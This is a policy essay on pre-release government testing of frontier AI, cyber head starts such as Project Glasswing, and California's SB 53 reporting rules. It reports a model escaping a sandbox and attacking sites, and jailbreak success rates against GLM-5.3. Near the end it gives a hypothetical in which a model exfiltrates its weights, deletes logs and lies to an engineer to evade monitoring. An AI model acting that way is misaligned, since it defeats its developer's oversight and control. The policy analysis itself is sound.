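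A company may find a government's request hard to refuse. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed three open questions: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary. WilmerHale expected that the framework's provisions might eventually appear in government contracts and procurement standards. A company that wanted to sell to the government would then have a strong reason to volunteer.

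This pressure helps anyone who wants early warning, because it makes a voluntary scheme work better than its legal terms suggest. It also makes the scheme less predictable. Unlike a law, a private request from the White House doesn't set out what a company must do or let it appeal to a court, and a later administration may ask for something else or for nothing.

### A framework few people have read

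The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this to CBS News and mentioned a meeting with industry partners, but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

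Officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August. They generally left out smaller firms and developers of open-source models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They complained that secrecy entrenches the largest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says.

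On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No reports of its publication seem to have appeared between then and early December.

Part of the scheme has to be secret to work. A developer who knew the benchmark questions could train a model to do well on them or, to avoid the designation, badly. A detailed list of the abilities that alarm the NSA could also help an attacker. These reasons for secrecy do not apply to the procedure. A small company would not need to see the test questions to know whom to contact, what it must hand over and how the government will protect its model.

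The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), also criticised the order because the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. The Federation also found no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can tell whether an organisation deserves the status.

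Its main proposal is to let federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Security agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers both manageable.

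A second group of people with security clearances could find errors in the government's tests, which would probably make its judgements more accurate without revealing the classified benchmark. This would help the public less, because a hospital that hears nothing about the tests or their errors would be no better prepared.

### Seventeen days without access

Britain set up its AI institute, AISI, in 2023, and leading developers have since let it test models before release. Around ten other countries have created similar bodies, often with British help. But the companies whose models matter most to AISI are American, so its access depends on their goodwill and, as became clear in September 2026, on the US government's.

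On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior US official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Earlier in the year the government had gone further and stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

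Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the British government's testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to AISI. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, "as quickly as possible". In the same month, its chief executive was calling on governments to help slow frontier AI development.

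The US administration then changed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access without offending the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. On 9 October, a new White House task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

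The interruption lasted 17 days, according to press reports. That is more than half of the 30 days Trump's order offers American testers, and a company can easily launch a model in that time. The official's explanation is understandable, since a government that learns of a new way to break into computers will want to fix its own first. But the same reasoning applies to the next country in the queue, and an ally that waits for the Americans to finish may not get the model until it is nearly public.

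Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on its privileged access and should do more work that does not depend on it. They suggest that it help British testing firms set standards and win contracts, and that it research ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. This is reasonable advice for an institute that wants to stay useful, but following it would not replace early access as a source of warning, because a private testing firm also needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

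### Burnham's proposals

On 29 November AISI sent a letter to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of it aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript posted by committee member Liam Byrne, gives the main passages. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said that on the current course, AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it was "highly uncertain" about this and about whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement.

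The institute also judged that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is probably the best example so far of what supporters of government testing hope for. Technical experts with connections to the companies formed a view about something that happens almost entirely inside those companies, and within a day a prime minister was repeating it in public, without a new model having to go on sale first. But the published passages describe a trend and name no particular model, so they could prompt a change in policy but would not help a bank decide which of its systems to repair. The institute's contribution is also hard to judge, because Burnham had been talking to the heads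 of the companies as well, and said that even they were becoming worried.

Burnham proposed four principles, which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes such as medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

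The third principle could matter most for models the public cannot use. Burnham told the committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has begun to try, would not have to wait for a company to prepare a version for testing. But Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published report, so even an embedded expert may be unable to share what they find.

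Burnham's fourth principle is hard to reconcile with the case for public release. He wanted developers to provide their models mainly to "good actors", which implies that somebody has to decide who those are. Under the American framework, companies and officials make that decision using unpublished criteria.

For now, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering AISI's help with evaluating their models. The government has promised another £500 million for projects that include frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Narayan said in October that ministers would legislate "wherever necessary". Until they do, a developer can decline AISI's offer, as Anthropic did twice in September.

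Voluntary access has some advantages. A company that volunteers may give testers more than a law would require, such as a version without safeguards and staff who can explain it. According to NIST, the parties to CAISI's agreements wrote them to be flexible enough for rapid changes in AI, whereas a statute might fix a list of tests that was out of date within a year. But the companies most worth testing may be the least willing, particularly if they have found something embarrassing or are afraid of losing a lead. A law could require access and leave the choice of tests to the institute, which would keep most of the flexibility.

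### Models with no release date

Government testing is usually scheduled around a product launch. Under Trump's order, the 30 days are counted back from the date a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners. If a company intends to keep a model for its own researchers, there is no such date and the period never begins. The order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but it gives them no particular reason to do so for a model they will never sell.

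CAISI's experience shows that this weakness comes from the timetable and that testers can work without one. Some of its 40 or more evaluations were of unreleased models, although a few of those models may just have been awaiting launch. A better trigger for testing would be the start of internal deployment or a measured jump in ability during training. Testers would then see the model at about the same time as the company's own researchers, even if the company delayed or cancelled its release.

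Earlier testing would have drawbacks for the developer. A model changes during training, so testers might have to repeat their work. Each additional copy or connection is also another opportunity for theft. The tests themselves can also do harm. In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing with internet access attacked a real software project, although the institute reported that no harm resulted. Testers can see a model's abilities most clearly when it has no safeguards, but that version can also do the most damage if they make a mistake.

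## The view that defenders should get a head start

When a government tester finds that a new model can break into common software, someone else still has to fix the software. Some people would therefore give defenders the model before attackers can get anything like it. A browser maker or a bank could then find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before the public gets access. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, uses the term "differential access" for the best-known arrangement of this kind, Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

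Defenders only have to finish their repairs before a dangerous ability spreads, so nobody has to contain it forever. The argument therefore depends largely on timing, and most of the relevant dates for Claude Mythos Preview are public.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of models that could be misused, and build safeguards into the models. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees about the threat, but she thinks the proposal would fail as a permanent policy because the cost of building such models falls over time.

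Although training the best models keeps getting more expensive, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls sharply over time. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wanted to stop novices from getting AI help to attack a power grid would therefore have to watch more and more people as the equipment required shrank. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because soil contains traces of uranium.

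She would instead use the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Some of the preparation uses the new model, for example to build better defensive software. Much of it, such as training the staff of power and water companies or planning how an economy would recover from a large attack, doesn't involve AI.

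Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can hold back the strongest models, especially their downloadable equivalents, for months or years. Testers and forecasters can also recognise a dangerous ability earlier, so preparation starts sooner. She supports both, and the second is a good argument for government testing of unreleased models.

She doesn't promise that any of this will be enough. If AI advances very fast, several threats may arrive within a few years, or the repairs may prove too hard. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that gradual adaptation would protect anyone from an AI system that was trying to take control, which *Beware delaying public deployment* presents as the most worrying danger.

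### Who got Mythos Preview, and what they found

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and that month the company began using an early version to search open-source software for flaws. It announced the model on 7 April and opened Project Glasswing to about 50 partners that build or maintain software many others depend on, including Cloudflare, Mozilla, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

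Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

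On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Under the terms described in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each newcomer had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

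This is a reasonable way to choose 200 organisations, since one fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Most of them had to prepare with weaker models. In October the company merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for security professionals, and created three tiers of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*.

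### How much the model added

A head start is worth having only if the restricted model can do something that public ones can't. The British government's AI Security Institute thought Mythos Preview could. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones and reports significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier partly disagreed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

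Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and largely reconciled these opinions by separating two skills. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own commands.

The evidence was clear for the second skill. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well models write exploits, into a single index and plotted models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen the two models score about the same, partly because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several older tests had become too easy to separate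 the best models.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities made public at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one new vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this work were raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

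If that is right, many defenders could have started before April with models already on sale, and Glasswing's money and publicity may have helped as much as the model did. The jump in writing exploits matters more after a maintainer publishes a fix, when anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks makes it much more dangerous to install updates late.

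### Repairs fall behind

In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maintainers privately and gives them a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic followed this practice for the flaws its models found in open-source software. Six outside security firms first tried to reproduce the suspected flaws and judged their severity. Maintainers received reports of the real ones and had to write fixes, which users then had to install.

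The model was far faster than the people at every later step. The table's figures come from the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports. The May figures for reports and repairs come from the copy that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
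| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and the maintainers fixed about three flaws a day. At that pace the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November would take almost four years to fix. To clear them in five months, maintainers would have to work about nine times as fast.

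The difficulty of writing a repair is not the main cause of the delay. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair, but in May it knew of repairs for only 75 of the 530 it had reported, so the average presumably leaves out the slow cases. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product built on a publicly available model, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

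The security company VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of these results. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, with just 15 added since early September. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 repairs, about 200 of them since September, and Anthropic hasn't reconciled the two counts. Even 629 repairs would cover only a small part of what the models found.

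Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. In September, Garrity (2026) compared the flaws that both had rated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The backlog of urgent work may therefore be little more than half as large as Claude's ratings suggest.

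VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates. This objection is weaker, since Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody else has already reported it. However, reviewers had examined only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and had given priority to the serious ones, so the rest may be less reliable. When curl's maintainers received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that sends findings without human review, they rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities, with nine still to assess.

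Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and the ledger partly addresses that complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that they haven't changed. This lets a company prove what it knew without helping attackers, though the hash can't show that the finding was important.

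### Counting the days

Mythos Preview was available only inside Anthropic for 42 days, from 24 February to 7 April, apart from any outside testing. The Glasswing partners also had it for the next 63 days, while the public had no Anthropic model of its class. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

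The buffer lasted until someone offered a similarly capable model without effective safeguards, because an attacker needs a model that will help with an attack. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai gave its own trusted partners a short head start. It published the weights by early September, about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

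Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this conclusion, but the American government's testers at CAISI had also just judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities.

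Moonshot, another Chinese company, published the weights of the next strong open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, 211 days after Mythos Preview was announced. The two intervals, of about five and seven months, fit the delay of four to seven months that AISI measured between closed models and open ones with similar hacking skills.

How close these models are to Mythos depends on the test. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, just above the 83.8% of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence of how close they are. CyberGym gives the model a description of an old flaw and asks for code that crashes the program, so the model doesn't have to find an unknown flaw. Epoch AI also considers the test almost exhausted because the best models score near the achievable maximum.

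Exploits are a better basis for comparison. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

GLM-5.3 was probably further behind in long attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete three of 13 multi-stage scenarios (23%) at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI lists a score of 29.2% for Mythos Preview on an Irregular benchmark of the same type, but that figure is the share of all runs that succeeded. A scenario completed in only some runs counts fully toward GLM-5.3's score but only partly toward Mythos Preview's, so the real difference is probably larger than six points. The two sets of scenarios may also differ.

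It is even harder to tell whether Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Kimi improved rapidly, but there is no Mythos score on the same test for comparison. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

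If attackers had roughly Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits from early September, defenders would be safe from a flaw only if finding, checking, reporting and repairing it, and then installing the repair, took less time than the buffer. Maintainers who received a report on 7 April and used all 90 days would have finished on 6 July, leaving users two months to update. For reports received after early June, the 90 days would have ended after GLM-5.3's weights arrived. More than two-thirds of the reports on Anthropic's dashboard came after 22 May, so a large share of the work probably started too late for the old timetable.

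Starting earlier would have helped outside defenders. If they had received the model on 24 February, they would have had 42 more days, over a quarter of the time they actually got before GLM-5.3. The model was unfinished then and Anthropic was still learning what it could do, so full access might not have been wise. But the company could have used those weeks to arrange security checks and agreements with the first partners.

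A faster timetable for fixes can partly replace a longer head start. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws instead of 90, and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that no one can still expect it to stay private for three months. The shorter deadline makes sense for a maintainer who can produce a fix in two weeks, but if a volunteer already has hundreds of reports waiting, the details may become public before there is a fix. Anthropic tries to include a suggested patch with each report and will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

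### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks increased soon after GLM-5.3's release. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier daily rate, and people think many of the breaches involved AI.

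The timing suggests that the buffer had ended. The resold access suggests that it had never fully applied to some attackers, since an illegal reseller can give criminals a closed model even if nobody publishes its weights. But the NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of existing ones, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

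This means that most of the victims probably had weaknesses that security experts had been warning about for years, rather than the deep, long-hidden flaws that Glasswing was looking for. Anthropic's advice in May was to require more than a password at login, tighten default network settings, keep thorough logs and install updates quickly, none of which required Mythos. For organisations that hadn't done these things by September, the buffer was largely wasted, and more time with a restricted model would have made little difference.

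It is unclear whether the head start prevented worse harm. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, and offers this as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had implied. But one would expect the same number if maintainers had fixed the dangerous flaws in time. Attackers may also have ignored difficult targets because easy ones were plentiful.

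Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This evidence is modest, because a criminal who runs a model on private hardware leaves no records with an AI company, and investigators may never learn which model was used. The NCSC's report seven weeks later mentioned open models, but it described cheap and frequent attacks rather than the single disaster some people had feared.

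These reports are consistent with a head start that protected some very important software but did little for ordinary organisations. Nobody can say how much damage it prevented without knowing what attackers would have done with the flaws that Mozilla, Cloudflare and the others fixed.

### Passing a warning on

Glasswing was Anthropic's own programme, and the company decided whom to warn. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a public system two years earlier. A "dual-use capability" is one that could do serious harm but may also help defenders, such as automatically finding software flaws.

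In their plan, someone who discovers such an ability, whether at an AI company, in government or in independent research, reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to the agencies responsible for that kind of danger. The agencies study the report, plan a response and bring in private companies where necessary. This happens before the information becomes public, to give defenders as much time as possible.

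O'Brien and colleagues modelled the plan on the way security researchers report software flaws, but it would start earlier. A whole industry would learn that a new AI ability will soon let someone find thousands of flaws, whereas an ordinary report alerts a maintainer to a flaw in one program. The industry's members would then have time to hire staff and agree on how to handle the flaw reports. The clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 deals mainly with flaws rather than new abilities.

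The plan depends on people reporting the right things. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. A company that fears liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while another might report nothing because it wasn't sure the law would protect it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a shared vocabulary for ranking reports, legal clarity for those who make them, and a named agency in charge of each type of risk.

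Experience with Glasswing suggests that the agencies receiving warnings need the most attention. Anthropic found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them, so a better route for warnings would only have lengthened the queue of unfixed flaws. A coordinator could still save maintainers some work by merging reports of the same flaw from different finders. It could also pay people to write repairs. O'Brien and colleagues' summary doesn't propose this, but it is an obvious next step given the 2026 figures.

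Some people would add a threat fusion centre, where analysts from government and industry combine such warnings with reports of ongoing attacks. If the analysts saw attackers trying to exploit a particular kind of flaw, they could ask maintainers to fix those flaws first. The order of repairs matters a great deal while only one in eight reported flaws has a known repair.

### Software and biology

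Early access suits software unusually well because the same model can find a weakness, demonstrate it and often write the fix. Someone is responsible for the faulty code, and one fix can reach millions of computers in days. Once users have installed it, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them.

Defenders can fix a software flaw by sending out an update, but they have no equivalent for a disease. If a model showed that a novice could make a dangerous virus, the defence might be a vaccine, which has to go through trials and be manufactured, or masks, which have to be made and stored. A warning is also harder to share. Software maintainers need the details of a flaw to fix it, but a detailed account of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous however many defenders have read it.

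Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks. Researchers could use a new model for parts of this work, especially drug development, but for most of it governments need money and a credible warning more than access to the model.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argued that refusals hamper defenders less in biology than in hacking, so the buffer may also last longer in biology. Anthropic said that a major reason safeguards for Mythos were so hard to build was that hacking has both helpful and destructive uses. But preparations in biology take longer, which uses up the extra time, and a published model whose refusals users can strip out would end the buffer there too.

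Toner thought the buffer for one biological danger had already begun when she wrote. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. She took this as a clear enough forecast to start work on the defences, which did not require using the model.

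## The view that the law should compel reports: California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI volunteered its warning about biological threats, and Anthropic chose which partners to warn through Project Glasswing. Some people want laws that compel companies to report, so that governments do not have to rely on such choices. They argue that a company knows far more about its unreleased models than any official does, and can stop sharing information when the news is bad. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

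Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. The others may have had no such failures or may have kept them secret. A company that discloses one incident may not disclose others. In September, Mission Local described a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an incident it had not made public, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May.

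Compulsory reporting also appeals to people who doubt that legislators know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that early rules may entrench bad policies, while late ones leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which can inform later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reports can help legislators in this way even if they never reach the public and are slow to reach officials. But to replace the warning that people would get from a public release, they must reach the public and reach officials quickly.

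### Who has to report

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then introduced SB 53, a weaker bill that requires neither. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can exceed the threshold by further training an older model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to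 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that trains an enormous model but sells nothing would fall below the revenue threshold, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about its internal use. It would have to report serious incidents, but the Act's fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. The leading companies earn enough from older products to stay above the threshold even if they withhold their newest models. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update these definitions.

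### What the public can read

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

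The framework must cover internal use as well as release. It must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it deals with the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Anyone can read the framework at any time, except for parts redacted for reasons such as trade secrets or national security. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the framework describes a procedure, so readers can't learn from it what the newest model can do. The company also chooses the procedure, although the law then requires the company to follow it.

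A developer must publish a transparency report about a model before or when it "deploys" that model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing a system card that contains this information.

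Under the Act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can share one with METR or CAISI for that purpose without publishing a transparency report. Project Glasswing seems to count as deployment, because Cloudflare, Mozilla and the other partners received Mythos Preview to use on their own software. On this reading, a company that gives defenders early access must also publish a report, and Anthropic did publish its system card on the day it announced the programme. A company never has to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps in-house.

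The Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies whether or not the developer is selling the model, so it gives readers some reason to believe what a company publishes about a model they can't try.

### The internal-use risk summary

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office.

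If companies file summaries only every three months, the state may not receive a report on a model until after it is public. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. A company that started using a similar model the day after filing a summary could announce it weeks before the next summary was due.

The Act also doesn't specify what a risk assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena warn that without a minimum standard, a company that has to report only when it has made an assessment has a reason to assess its models less rigorously or not at all. The safety framework partly prevents this, since a company that has promised to assess internal use must keep the promise. How much an official learns still depends on how thorough an assessment the company promised.

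Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The Act exempts the summaries from public records requests because they might contain information that threatens public safety. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. In a legislative hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener said companies would instead send them to Cal OES in confidence.

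The Act expressly allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not expressly allow them to share the internal-use summaries. If a company reported in a summary that its newest model had begun to do most of its AI research, the officials who read it would have no express authority to tell anyone who could act on it. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since the federal government would need to know about surprising progress in AI research. They accept that companies need confidentiality, but a summary can be shared with another agency without being made public.

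### What counts as a critical safety incident

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the Act require actual harm. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft or tampering, "that results in death or bodily injury"; a loss of control with the same result; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

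The fourth does not require an injury. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose a company lets an unreleased model maintain its computer systems. During this work, and not as part of a test, the model copies its own weights to an outside server, deletes the log entries that recorded the transfer, and tells an engineer that a faulty disk caused the gap in the logs. The model has deceived its developer to defeat the monitoring, and a copy that the company cannot switch off plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely. The company would have to report the incident even though nobody has been harmed.

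If a criminal gang stole the same weights, SB 53 would not require the company to tell the state that criminals had its best model. The fourth category wouldn't apply because no model had deceived anyone, and the other three wouldn't apply until somebody suffered harm. Theft was one of the main dangers METR described in unreleased models, and an early warning would be especially valuable because officials could prepare before the thieves used the model. Arnold and Llerena would make theft and loss of control reportable even without harm. According to the Assembly committee, legislators had responded to the bill's opponents by narrowing some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

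The definition mattered in August, when a Cal OES official told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold".

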